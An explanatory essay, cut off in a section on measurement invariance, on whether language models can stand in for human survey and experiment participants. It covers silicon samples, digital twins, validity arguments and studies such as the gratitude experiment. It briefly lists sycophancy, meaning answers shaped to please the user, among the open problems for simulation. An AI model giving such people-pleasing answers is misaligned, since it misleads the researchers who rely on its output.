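# Language Models as Stand-ins for Human Participants, and Whether They Need Human Concepts

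## What it means to use a language model in place of a participant

Psychologists, political scientists, pollsters and market researchers learn about people mainly by asking them questions and running experiments on them. In work that began in 2022 and 2023, some of these researchers put the same questions to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and treat the output as evidence about people. A language model used this way is a proxy, meaning that its answers replace those of human participants. Proxies appeal to researchers largely because they cost less. One team spent $2,125 on exploratory research with proxies and estimated that human participants would have cost $375,000, according to Nautilus' *Why Are We Using Machines to Study Our Inner Lives?* (2026). Researchers disagree about what would make a proxy's answers good evidence about people.

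### One experiment, run twice

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, ran 19 studies on American participants and then repeated each one on simulated copies of the same people. In one study, some participants spent two minutes writing about a time they felt sincerely grateful for someone's help, while a comparison group described their morning routine. Both groups then rated how grateful, thankful and appreciative they felt on a scale from 1 to 7. The routine group averaged 5.19 and the gratitude group 6.00, so writing about gratitude raised the rating by 0.81.

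For the simulated version, the team used GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025. They queried it once for each participant and included that person's answers to an earlier survey in the prompt. The model generated a passage and then the ratings. The simulated ratings averaged 4.34 in the routine group and 5.67 in the gratitude group, a difference of 1.33. A researcher with only the simulated data would have correctly concluded that recalling a kindness makes people report more gratitude, but would have overestimated the effect by more than 60 percent. The simulated ratings also varied less. In the gratitude group, their standard deviation was 0.71, compared with 1.33 for the human participants.

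A language model and a participant produce ratings in different ways. A participant remembers an event, perhaps feels something as a result, and reports on that feeling. The model has no such event to remember. It generates the kind of text that a person with this survey record might write, and then a rating that fits the text. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes synthetic samples as "predictions, not measurements" of public opinion. Verasight is a polling firm that sells surveys of real people, so it has a stake in this distinction, but the gratitude study supports it.

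### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a network with a very large number of adjustable weights. Given a text, it computes the probability of each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers set the weights by training the network to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing. Most then train the model further on human or AI ratings of its answers, which is called preference training. The University of Michigan's *What AI is teaching us about the human mind* explains that the usual design, the transformer, works through a sentence one word at a time by computing relations between each word and the words before it. To produce an answer, software picks a probable next word, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the software always picks the most probable word.

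Researchers partly choose what counts as a language model's answer to a survey question. For a question about the morality of drinking alcohol with four options, the model assigns a probability to each option before the software prints a letter. A researcher can record the letter, treat the four probabilities as the spread of opinion in a population, or ask the model to write out the answers of 30 different people. According to Stanford University's *Social science researchers use AI to simulate human subjects*, Nicole Meister and colleagues at Stanford compared such methods and found that the probabilities matched the spread of human answers poorly, while asking for 30 answers came closer.

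### Three ways of making a proxy

The simplest method is to describe a person in the prompt. A set of respondents simulated this way is called a silicon sample. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) started from an experiment in which 522 people rated the accuracy of political news headlines from 0 to 10, some of whom saw an AI-generated credibility label beside each headline. For every rating, the researchers wrote a matching prompt that gave the participant's political affiliation and, where available, age bracket, gender and education, followed by the headline and any label. The model had to return a single whole number.

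Hoq and Weninger gave three models the same prompts. People rated headlines that leaned their own way about half a point higher than headlines that leaned the other way. Compared with the human gap, the gap was 86 percent as large for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, 36 percent as large for Google's Gemma 2, and absent for a small version of Meta's Llama 3.2. A finding about how well language models stand in for people therefore means little unless we know which model was tested.

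A digital twin replaces the short description with a record of one real person. The twins in the gratitude study were based on participants' answers to more than 500 questions, collected over four survey waves that took 145 minutes on average. The record included 279 questions on personality and 85 on cognitive ability, along with economic preferences, pricing choices and classic experiments on bias. All of it, about 128,000 characters, went into the prompt before the new question. Another team built twins of more than 1,000 people from transcripts of two-hour interviews. In both cases, all the twins use the same underlying model and differ only in the text it receives.

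Researchers fine-tune a model by continuing its training on records of what human participants did, which shifts its weights towards predicting human responses. The best-known example is Centaur, which was fine-tuned on more than 10 million responses from 160 psychology studies. According to Nautilus, it closely predicted responses in experiments outside its training data. Researchers can also combine the methods. Peng and colleagues tried Centaur as the base for their twins and got worse results than with GPT, though they say the way they formatted the questions may have caused this.

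### What researchers use proxies for

The least demanding use is piloting. *Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), a report for the American pollsters' association AAPOR, lists testing a questionnaire before fielding it as one use of AI respondents. Such a test can expose broken skip patterns, the rules that route people past questions that do not apply to them. *UnexpectedParrots* (2026) uses simulated answers similarly in designing experiments, as evidence about an instrument that people will take later. If a simulated answer is wrong at this stage, researchers can still use the human data to correct the mistake.

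Rothschild and colleagues also list filling in answers missing from a finished survey and generating synthetic data. With synthetic data, the model's errors become errors in the result. A pollster who uses a silicon sample to estimate what share of the public holds an opinion needs that share to be right, both overall and within each subgroup the pollster reports.

Estimating an experiment's effect depends only on the difference between the groups, so an error that is the same in every group cancels out. Luke Hewitt and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate American responses to 476 experimental treatments, and the predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the measured ones, according to Stanford University. But errors do not always cancel. In the gratitude study, the simulated average was 0.85 too low in one group and 0.33 too low in the other, and this difference inflated the effect.

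Predicting how one person will answer is even harder, because a proxy can get every group average right and still be wrong about which person gives which answer. The most ambitious use is to explain how people think. Centaur's creators hope to contribute to a "unified theory of cognition", in which psychologists would learn something about how people organise information by studying how the model does it.

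Whether a language model is an acceptable stand-in depends on the stakes as well as the type of estimate. Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab and colleagues drew up rules for political parties that want to use simulated focus groups. Novelli describes the rules in an interview with Karpas in *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (2026). Under these rules, parties may use simulated groups for internal brainstorming, but not to decide whether to enter an alliance. Novelli's team rules out simulation where the aim is to learn how voters make sense of politics.

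### How far the practice has spread

The public research dataset used to build the gratitude study's twins had about 15,000 downloads when Peng and colleagues reported on it. Political scientists have applied the method to live elections. In *Polling Without People*, published in November 2026, Jonaitis, Corcoran and colleagues examined whether silicon samples could mimic respondents in polling for that month's US midterms.

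Commercial use became widely visible in March 2026, when the news site Axios cited a figure on public trust in doctors and nurses without at first disclosing that it came from a simulation. The source was Aaru, a New York start-up valued at about a billion dollars. Key (2026) recounts the episode in *It's kind of like magic* and describes established pollsters adopting simulated respondents too. YouGov bought Yabble, a pioneer of synthetic responses, in 2024, and Savanta now sells clients access to "Virtual Personas". In market research, Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs tested simulated shoppers against 57 surveys in which 9,300 people had rated personal-care products. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Can AI predict what customers will buy?* that the test compared the simulations with survey answers, not purchases.

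The Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, is wary of synthetic respondents. Its head of methods, Courtney Kennedy, explained in May 2026 that "Polling is fundamentally about humans" (*Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy*, 2026). In September, Pew published a test in which synthetic surveys built from digital twins estimated public opinion poorly (Smith, 2026, *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*). A month later, Dimock (2026), in *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls*, listed synthetic surveys among the reasons the coming election would be hard to poll. All this is evidence of money and attention, but it does not establish what share of published studies or polls rely on proxies.

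In the *Nature* essay *Artificial intelligence and the future of public opinion research*, Hillygus, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) argue that generative AI is changing every stage of survey work unusually quickly. They consider the replacement of human respondents a real risk, but think a measured response is justified because survey research has adapted to new technology many times before. The essay relies on the expertise of these nine survey researchers and presents no new data. The historical comparison is also imperfect, because the telephone and the web changed how pollsters reached people, whereas a language model used as a proxy replaces the people being surveyed.

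### Answers, concepts and process

Much of the disagreement over proxies is about how a model arrives at its answers. A concept is what a person or model uses to sort things into kinds and draw inferences about them. Someone with the concept "bird" groups robins with penguins but not with bats, and expects an unfamiliar animal to hatch from an egg if told that it is a bird. A concept representation is the internal state that encodes the concept. Psychologists infer it from people's judgments, such as how similar a robin seems to a penguin. Researchers can collect the same judgments from a model and can also inspect its activations, the numbers that the network computes while processing a word such as "bird". Concept alignment is the degree to which a model's concept representations are organised and used as people's are.

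Survey answers depend on concepts. To rate the risk of nuclear power, a person must apply some notion of risk to what they know or fear about reactors, then choose a point on a scale. A language model standing in for a person can therefore resemble people in its answers (output match), in the concepts behind those answers, or in the process that leads from the concepts to the answers.

A model that resembles people in one respect may not resemble them in the others. Nautilus compares this to a digital and an analogue clock. The digital display can be used to predict the position of the analogue clock's hands at any hour, but not its ticking. Centaur predicts human responses well, but it treated cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" as morally equivalent to cutting it off "to shave him". Few people would confuse the two, and the model most likely relied on the similar wording and made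 little use of any concept of humiliation.

Another of the 19 studies by Peng and colleagues suggests that the twins reach their answers differently from people. It tested the default effect, people's tendency to stay with whichever option is preset. The human participants showed the effect when choosing a green energy plan but not when deciding about organ donation, while their twins showed a strong effect for organ donation and none for green energy. Organ donation is the subject of a famous 2003 paper on defaults, and the researchers suspect training leakage, which occurs when the text a model was trained on includes a study's materials or results. If they are right, the twins were reproducing a published finding rather than choosing as an ordinary participant would.

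These cases complicate the inference from human-like answers to human-like concepts. Lisa Argyle and colleagues made this inference in a founding study of the field, writing that GPT-3's human-like output "stems from human-like underlying concept associations", as Key quotes them. But a model's answers can closely match people's for other reasons.

Researchers have given four broad answers about which of the three has to match, and for which use. The first is that matching output is enough, however the answers arose. Hoq and Weninger apply this test by checking whether simulated data lead to the same conclusions as human data under the same analysis. The second is that the model must share human concepts, because otherwise there is little reason to expect the match to hold on questions that nobody has yet put to people. The third, represented by the Stanford sociologist David Broska, is that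 human data can make up for a poor match through calibration, which uses a sample of real answers to correct the estimates from simulated ones. The fourth is that no degree of match justifies replacement. Lin (2025), in *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, accordingly counts substituting model data for human evidence as a fallacy in its own right.

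## The view that matching human answers is enough

On this view, a language model can stand in for people if it gives the answers they would give, however it arrives at them. Defenders of the view treat the model as an instrument and judge it by its track record. The economists Horton, Filippas and Manning (2023) argue in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* that economists study how people behave without studying neurons, and can likewise use a language model without understanding how it works. Their test is whether simulations speed up discovery. All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs such simulations.

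Horton and colleagues call the simulated person *Homo silicus*, after *Homo economicus*, the rational agent of economic theory. Critics have long complained that no real person is that rational. Milton Friedman replied in 1953 that economists should test a theory by its predictions, whether or not its assumptions are realistic. If he is right, a proxy that predicts people's answers does not need human psychology. Horton and colleagues offer Friedman's argument as one of several replies to critics, and they still want human data to confirm whatever a simulation suggests.

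### Trusting a process that nobody can inspect

Friedman defended theories whose assumptions anyone can read, but nobody can follow the billions of calculations behind a language model's answer. Philosophers faced this problem earlier with computer simulations. Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who does not know all the steps that bear on whether its result is right, and essentially opaque if human limits make knowing them impossible. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, accept that simulations can be essentially opaque but argue that scientists can still have good reason to believe the results.

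Their argument adapts reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. In their version, computational reliabilism, the process is a simulation, and it counts as reliable if it gives trustworthy results most of the time. They borrow an example from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, in which a good espresso from a reliable machine makes it more likely that the next cup will be good, whereas a good espresso from an unreliable machine is luck. People can tell whether the machine is reliable without looking inside it, but only after trying many cups. Durán has since extended the theory to algorithms in general, and *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) applies it to medical AI.

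Durán and Formanek describe four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable, some of which apply to language models better than others. One is verification and validation. Verification checks that a program correctly solves the equations behind it, but a language model has no equations describing a survey respondent. Validation compares output with measurements, which researchers can do wherever they have human answers. Another source is robustness, when differently built models give the same result. Two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy agreed closely on when infections would peak, though one put the share of people infected 5 to 10 percent higher. Agreement among language models is weaker evidence, because developers train them on much of the same text. The other two sources are a history of successes and failures, and expert judgement, which Durán and Formanek consider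 weak on its own.

A record of matching human answers also has to come from the same process the researcher is using. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) examines four choices behind any silicon sample: the model, its temperature or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail in the prompt, and the way of sampling answers on a scale. A researcher who changes one of these arguably has a new instrument with no record yet. Durán and Formanek similarly warn about applying a historically successful method in a completely different field.

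A language model's reliability is a reason to believe its output, but some researchers also ask whether the model represents people at all. In *LLM-based Simulations of Human Behavior in Psychological Research*, Flórez Sánchez (2025) distinguishes between distrustful and trustful stances. Distrustful researchers want the model itself to share properties with the mind, as a scale model does with a bridge, or at least want an account of its internal processing. Trustful researchers consider accurate output enough if the simulation is built and used carefully.

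The trustful stance can draw on inferentialism, an account of scientific representation that Mauricio Suárez proposed in 2004. On this account, a model represents its target only if scientists intend it to stand for the target and can use it to draw inferences about the target. A related account, artifactualism, focuses on how scientists construct the model. Either account would allow a language model to represent voters without sharing their concepts. But a model can represent its target inaccurately, so only a comparison with voters can show whether the inferences are true.

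### The founding studies

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022), in *Out of One, Many*, set out what such a comparison should show. They defined algorithmic fidelity as the degree to which relationships between ideas, attitudes and social context in a model mirror those in human groups, and proposed four minimum criteria:

1. People cannot tell the model's responses from human ones.
2. Readers can infer key facts about the person described in the prompt from the response.
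3. The response follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
4. The responses show the same relationships between ideas, demographics and behaviour as human data.

The team set no numerical thresholds and asked instead for repeated support across groups and data sources.

They tested GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Internet text overrepresents some kinds of people, so they took the mix of people from a real survey. The estimate adds up P(*V* | *B*) × P(*B*) over all backgrounds, where *V* is a vote and *B* is a respondent's background. The survey supplies P(*B*), how common each background is, and the model supplies only P(*V* | *B*), how likely a person with that background is to cast that vote.

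In the first study, GPT-3 listed four words that a person with a given background might use to describe Democrats or Republicans. The team hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 lists, some written by people and some by GPT-3. The judges thought 61.7 percent of the human lists and 61.2 percent of GPT-3's were written by people. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1 percent of the human lists and 52.8 percent of GPT-3's. Random guessing would have been correct 33 percent of the time.

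The second study compared the votes GPT-3 generated for three presidential elections with those respondents reported to the American National Election Studies. The correlations below are tetrachoric, a type designed for yes-or-no data.

| Election | Human respondents voting Republican | GPT-3's average probability of a Republican vote | Correlation, all respondents | Correlation, independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
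| 2012 | 40.4% | 39.1% | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| 2016 | 47.7% | 43.2% | 0.92 | 0.41 |
| 2020 | 41.2% | 47.2% | 0.94 | 0.02 |

Much of this agreement probably comes from the prompts, which stated each respondent's party and ideology. GPT-3 matched the votes of 97 percent of strong partisans in every election, but those of only 53 to 62 percent of independents. Argyle and colleagues reply that independents are hard for anyone to predict.

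In the third study, the team gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven questions and had it predict the twelfth. They then used Cramér's V, which runs from 0 to 1, to measure how strongly each pair of answers was associated. The simulated associations differed from the human ones by −0.026 on average, although overestimates and underestimates cancel out in that figure. The team concluded that once researchers have established fidelity in a domain, they can use the model before collecting human data, or without any. *Framework-Based Qualitative Analysis of Free Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) goes further and holds that high fidelity by definition suggests that the model's beliefs will generalise to people. But researchers can measure fidelity only on questions that people have already answered, so they have to infer that it extends to new ones.

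Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, simulated experiments rather than surveys. They thought experiments might be harder to simulate because people's actions sometimes contradict their answers. One was the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and both get nothing if the other refuses. They simulated 10,000 pairs of players, varying only the players' surnames and titles. With text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, simulated players accepted nearly all offers of $5 or more and rarely accepted $0 or $1, much as people do. With the smaller models, acceptance hardly depended on the offer.

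The team also simulated Stanley Milgram's obedience study, in which an experimenter orders the participant to give a protesting victim increasingly strong electric shocks. Of 100 simulated participants, 75 continued to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40. Because the models' training data almost certainly included descriptions of Milgram's study, the team also wrote a new obedience scenario.

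In their last experiment, the researchers asked simulated participants to estimate quantities such as the melting point of aluminium. With newer models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4, most gave exactly the right figure, 660 degrees Celsius. The researchers call this hyper-accuracy distortion and suspect that preference training for truthfulness causes it. A change that improves a model as an assistant can therefore make it a worse stand-in for human participants.

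Horton and colleagues ran their first simulations on GPT-3 and have since repeated them on newer models. In a 1986 survey, about 82 percent of respondents thought it unfair for a shop to raise the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a storm. GPT-4 rated the increase as unfair when the prompt described a socialist and as more acceptable when it described a libertarian. Left-leaning personas remained more critical even when the researchers had GPT-4 write new scenarios intended to overturn the result. But in about half the combinations of political label and price, all 100 runs gave the same answer, and it seems unlikely that 100 real conservatives or socialists would all agree.

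In *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), Dillion, Tandon and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's moral judgments with average human ratings of 464 scenarios, from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car, and found a correlation of 0.95. They called the result "just one anecdote" and suggested that moral judgments may be unusually easy to predict because they depend on features that are obvious in the text, such as an intentional act and a vulnerable victim. GPT-3.5 did worse where intuitions conflict. For example, people condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. The researchers also warned that a language model approximates the average judgment better than the variation around it, and in that sense can act as only one participant.

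Later results are more mixed. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites simulations of a European survey in which the median correlation between simulated and real country averages was −0.03, rising to 0.52 when the prompt named the country. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that samples from GPT-5.4 still differ meaningfully from human samples.

### A more cautious version

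In *Position*, Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025) defend simulation for more limited uses: piloting and exploratory studies, in which researchers look for ideas worth testing. They would hold off on running complete studies without human participants until researchers have made progress on five problems: too little variety in the answers, bias in simulating particular groups, sycophancy (answers shaped to please the user), alienness and generalisation.

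Anthis and colleagues use "alienness" to mean matching people on the surface through mechanisms unlike theirs. For instance, some language models add numbers by rotating them around a helix. This would not be a problem if only the answers mattered. Anthis and colleagues think it depends on the science, since macroeconomics may need little detail about individual minds, while cognitive psychology depends on it. Generalisation is the problem of staying accurate with populations and measures that researchers have not yet studied. To test it, they want researchers to register a simulation's predictions publicly before anyone collects the human data, ideally beside forecasts by human experts. They had not yet seen anyone do this.

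Expert forecasts are a useful baseline for simulations because some experimental results are easy to guess. Horton and colleagues argue that simulations need not be very accurate to be useful, since trained social scientists are poor at predicting experiments. But Anthis and colleagues report that in the large set of experiments Hewitt's team simulated, laypeople scored 84 percent on an adjusted measure of accuracy and GPT-4 scored 91 percent. Experiments that people find hard to predict would better test what simulation adds.

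Exploration also carries a risk that later human data may not correct. A follow-up study with people will expose a simulation's false positive, but if the simulation misses an effect that people have, the researcher may drop the idea and never run the study. Horton and colleagues count such false negatives among the ways simulation can harm research.

### The Lucas critique

A language model's record of matching human answers comes from past conditions, but social scientists often want to know what people will do when conditions change. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas raised this problem for models used to guide economic policy. People's habits are partly responses to the policies in force, so a rule that fits their past behaviour can fail once a government changes policy. *LLM Economist* (2025) discusses the example of taxation. An economist might calculate the best tax rate from how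 strongly people respond to taxes, but that response shifts when rates change, so the economist has to recalculate it. A model that captured why people respond as they do would have a better chance of predicting the shift.

Reliabilism has the same limit. Durán and Formanek expect a process that is reliable in one situation to be reliable in a similar one, all else being equal. But one attraction of proxies is that researchers can use them when conditions differ. *Position* (2026), a paper on forecasting AI's effect on jobs, points out that researchers can place simulated workers in hypothetical futures that historical data do not cover, but cautions that the simulated workers' behaviour may reflect quirks of the model.

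The founding election study contains a small test of this, because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. Between 2012 and 2016, the Republican share rose among both human and simulated voters. Between 2016 and 2020, it fell by 6.5 percentage points among the human respondents but rose by 4 points in the simulation. The correlation across individuals was still highest in 2020, so GPT-3 captured which kinds of people vote Republican even though it got the direction of the change wrong. This evidence is suggestive at most, since it comes from a single election and the 2020 prompts lacked two of the ten background details used earlier.

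Horton and colleagues discuss a clearer case from outside social science, in which Vafa and colleagues trained a language model on New York taxi rides recorded as sequences of turns. The model predicted routes between new pairs of points highly accurately. But the street map implied by its predictions omitted some streets and included others that do not exist, and the model's accuracy fell sharply when the researchers introduced detours.

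Horton and colleagues reply that language models are less exposed to the Lucas critique than older simulations, whose agents followed fixed rules. A researcher can describe a new policy in the prompt, and the model can work out a response. They also suggest putting economic theory into the prompt, so that less depends on what the model has absorbed. To test this, they created simulated players who each cared only about fairness, the total payoff or themselves. They mixed these types to fit human choices in simple games of dividing money, then used the same mixture to predict choices in more complex games.

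Across four models, the mean squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models given no such instructions. This is a real improvement, but the typical error in the share of players choosing an option was still about 31 percentage points, down from 43. The complex games also came from the same 2002 paper as the simple ones, so they were new to the mixture but had probably appeared in the models' training data.

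This reply also gives up part of the original view. Flórez Sánchez observes that the trustful stance assumes a model predicts well because it has captured the causes of the behaviour. If so, a match with past answers is evidence that the model has captured those causes, and a researcher facing new conditions needs a model that has captured the causes as well as matched the answers.

### Do human samples do any better?

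Defenders of proxies can answer that researchers also trust human samples because of their record, and that results from those samples can fail to transfer too. Economists have long run experiments on undergraduates at elite universities, believing that the choice of sample would rarely matter. Laboratory results do not always hold in the field, and researchers use theory and further experiments to argue that a particular result will hold there.

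Horton and colleagues had 43 language models choose between two applicants for a dishwashing job, with and without a minimum wage of $15 an hour. The minimum wage shifted hiring towards more experienced workers, by about one month of experience when the prompt left out the usual wage and about three months when it gave the usual wage as $12. When the usual wage was missing, the models may have inferred it from the wages the applicants requested. Horton and colleagues think human managers would plausibly do the same, in which case an experiment on people would have the same weakness, but they did not test this conjecture.

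The comparison shows that past success does not guarantee future success for either kind of sample. But researchers can more easily investigate why a human sample failed. Undergraduates differ from other adults in age, schooling and income, and a researcher can recruit people who vary in each of these to find out which matters. When a language model proxy fails, the cause may be training text that the researcher cannot see or preference training that the developer has not described, and recruiting a different sample will not reveal which.

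## The view that the model must share human concepts

Researchers who cannot tell why a proxy failed also struggle to predict when it will fail again. Some therefore require the model to share the human concepts that a study is about, as well as match people's answers. Zhang and Ma (2026) take this position in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. They hold that a digital twin's answers are comparable to a person's only if similar processes produce them and the scores relate to other measures in the same way. Their reasons come from an old debate in psychology about what a questionnaire measures.

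### What a questionnaire measures

In psychology, a construct is an attribute, such as extraversion, that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from what people say and do. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) sets out how to check such an inference. The check is simple when researchers have an independent measure of what a test should predict. For example, they can give trainee pilots a test, record who later flies well and compute the correlation. Cronbach and Meehl call this criterion-oriented validation. Nobody has an independent measure of extraversion, so psychologists can only check whether the scores behave as a theory of extraversion predicts, for example by rising with the number of friends a person has. Cronbach and Meehl call the theory's predicted links, among constructs and between constructs and behaviour, a nomological network.

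Researchers who judge proxies only by how well their outputs match human answers are in effect using criterion-oriented validation, with the human answers as the criterion. Construct validity also requires that the measure capture the attribute it is said to measure.

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) proposed a simpler definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. A thermometer meets this condition because heat makes its liquid expand. A test could show every correlation in the nomological network and still fail the condition if something other than the attribute produced its scores.

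Applied to proxies, these ideas give an argument in four steps:

1. A study asks questions in order to measure a construct, such as how much people blame someone for an act.
2. The answers are evidence about that construct only if it helps produce them.
3. A respondent who lacks the concept of blame has to produce a rating in some other way.
4. That respondent's ratings are therefore about something else, even when they match everyone else's.

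The third step fits judgments better than traits. People need a concept of blame to judge blame, but an extravert can fill in a personality questionnaire without any concept of extraversion. A proxy instructed to answer as an extravert, by contrast, has no social life to report and relies on what its training text associates with extraverts. Its answers would not measure the trait even if it grasped the human concept perfectly.

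The second step assumes that the researcher is using the proxy to measure something. A defender of proxies can reply that the aim is only to predict what people will say, and that a prediction does not have to be caused by what it predicts. A falling barometer is good evidence of a coming storm, although the storm does not move the needle. But the barometer works because low air pressure is a cause of both the reading and the storm. A forecaster who knows this also knows that the needle will fall when someone carries the barometer up a mountain, whatever the weather. If a proxy's answers depend on the same things as people's answers, researchers have a similar reason to trust them in new conditions, and some idea of when not to.

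### Right answers from the wrong feature

A made-up example shows what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose that people rate how much blame an act deserves by one rule and a proxy follows another:

- People: blame = 2 + 3 × intent + 2 × damage
- Proxy: blame = 2 + 5 × damage

Intent and damage are each 1 if present and 0 if absent.

| Case | Intent | Damage | People's rating | Proxy's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
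| Harmless act | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Deliberate damage | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Accidental damage | 0 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Attempted harm | 1 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

People's ratings and the proxy's agree perfectly on harmless acts and deliberate damage. Any rule of the form 2 + *a* × intent + (5 − *a*) × damage gives the same ratings in those cases, so a researcher who collects only them cannot determine *a*. Ratings of failed attempts and accidents do depend on *a*. People blame a failed attempt more than an accident, while the proxy's ratings put them in the reverse order. An experiment that varied intent while holding damage constant would find an effect of 3 points in people and none in the proxy.

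Centaur made a similar mistake when it confused shaming an elder with shaving him. Both are done by cutting off his beard, and only the purpose differs. The blame example also suggests that GPT-3.5 could have closely matched human moral judgments while ignoring either intentions or outcomes, if bad intentions and bad outcomes mostly went together in the scenarios that Dillion and colleagues used.

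Descriptions of people raise the same problem, which Zhang and Ma call unintended confounding. Telling a model that a respondent is 65 may lead it to answer as though the person is retired or in poor health, because those things go together in its training text. This spoils an experiment intended to isolate the effect of age, though it does little harm in a survey of real 65-year-olds, many of whom are retired.

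In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 recent language models the profiles of 100 Lithuanian employees, changed the profiles one field at a time, and had the models fill in questionnaires about work. Changing whether the employee was a manager moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations on average, close to the difference of 0.46 between real managers and other staff. Changing the employee's gender moved them by only 0.06, and the human data showed no reliable gender difference. This result is good for the models but ambiguous, because real managers probably also differ from other staff in education and pay. A model that implicitly changed those along with the job would match the human difference too.

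The blame example shows that a proxy can agree with people on the cases a researcher sampled and still disagree on others. It does not show that a proxy must share the human concept for every use, since a researcher who wants the average rating of deliberate damage gets the right number from the damage-only proxy. Comparing the proxy's answers with people's on accidents and failed attempts would also reveal the fault without examining its concepts, so careful sampling can provide some of the assurance that the argument seeks from shared concepts.

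A table of the four human ratings would pass every test above without any concept of blame, but it would have no rating for a reckless driver, who does not intend harm and is not merely unlucky. Shared concepts matter more as a study moves further from cases that researchers have already checked with people.

### Similar in what respects?

The demand that a model share human concepts fits the distrustful stance that Flórez Sánchez describes. Some philosophers of science require a model to share properties with its target (similarity), while others require it to have the same abstract structure (isomorphism), as a metro map keeps the order of the stations but not the distances between them. For language models, a weak version of the requirement is that the model's algorithm correspond in some way to human mental processes, and a strong version is that the model also simulate biological processing.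 Flórez Sánchez considers such requirements unfeasible in the short term, because scientists understand the mind too poorly to say what the model should correspond to.

Any two things are alike in some respect, so a similarity account is useful only once researchers say which respects matter. For concepts there are at least five candidates, listed here roughly from weak to strong.

| What the model shares | Example with blame | Research use that plausibly needs it |
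|---|---|---|
| The same sorting of cases | It counts the same acts as blameworthy | Checking which questions belong on a scale |
| The same similarity structure | It treats recklessness as closer to negligence than to bad luck | Finding redundant questions, mapping how people relate topics |
| The same inferences | On learning that damage was accidental, it lowers the rating | Predicting the direction of an experiment's effect |
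| The same causal role | Its representation of intent changes the rating as intent does in people | Explaining how people reach a judgment |
| The same spread across people | Some simulated people weigh intent heavily and others damage | Estimating subgroups, correlations and the sample size a study needs |

The order is rough because a model could meet the last requirement without meeting the one before it. It could reproduce how attitudes vary across a population without reaching any single answer the way a person would. Some uses need none of the five requirements. For example, a model only has to follow a questionnaire's instructions to find a broken skip pattern.

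Some evidence supports the weaker kinds of sharing. In *Measuring How LLMs Internalize Human Psychological Concepts*, Hamada, Fujisawa and colleagues (2025) found that language models could sort, with some accuracy, items from 43 psychological questionnaires into the constructs the items were written to measure. Zhang and Ma compared the words that people and three models associate with a given word, and found that the human and model associations formed partly overlapping groups.

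Models also draw many of the inferences that people's answers support. In *From Five Dimensions to Many* (2026), Liu, Lu and colleagues gave models 816 people's answers to a personality questionnaire and had the models answer nine other questionnaires as those people. The correlations between questionnaires strongly resembled the human ones. Hsu, Chou and Chen, in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, found the same resemblance across 14 models, but the simulated correlations were consistently too strong. Researchers can therefore use such simulations to learn the direction of a relationship, but would be misled about its size.

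The causal role of a model's concepts matters most when researchers use the model to explain thinking. Lin (2025), in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*, treats this as a separate application from simulating respondents and holds that it requires researchers to intervene on the model's internal states. Reproducing the variation across people is another problem. According to *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), the team that built digital twins from two-hour interviews acknowledged that twins can predict a person's answers well and still misrepresent how attitudes vary together across the sample.

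### Whether questionnaires keep their structure

Psychologists already have a test of whether a questionnaire measures the same thing in two groups of people, and several teams have applied it to people and language models. It starts from a simple model of an answer:

*x* = τ + λ*w* + ε

Here *x* is a person's answer to one questionnaire item, such as "I am someone who is outgoing, sociable", and *w* is their level of the trait. The loading λ measures how strongly the item reflects the trait, τ is the answer expected at a trait level of zero, and ε is everything else that affects the answer. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations between items. On a well-made Big Five questionnaire, which measures five broad personality traits, the items form five groups, and each group loads mainly on its own factor.

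A questionnaire has measurement invariance if people with the same trait level have the same distribution of answers whichever group they belong to. Cipriani, Okopnyi and colleagues (2025), in *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales*, tested four levels of it:

- **Configural:** the same items belong to the same factors in both groups.
- **Metric:** the loadings are also equal, so researchers can compare how much the trait varies in each group.
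- **Scalar:** the values of τ are equal too, so researchers can compare the groups' average trait levels.
- **Residual:** the variance of ε is also equal, so researchers can compare raw scores.

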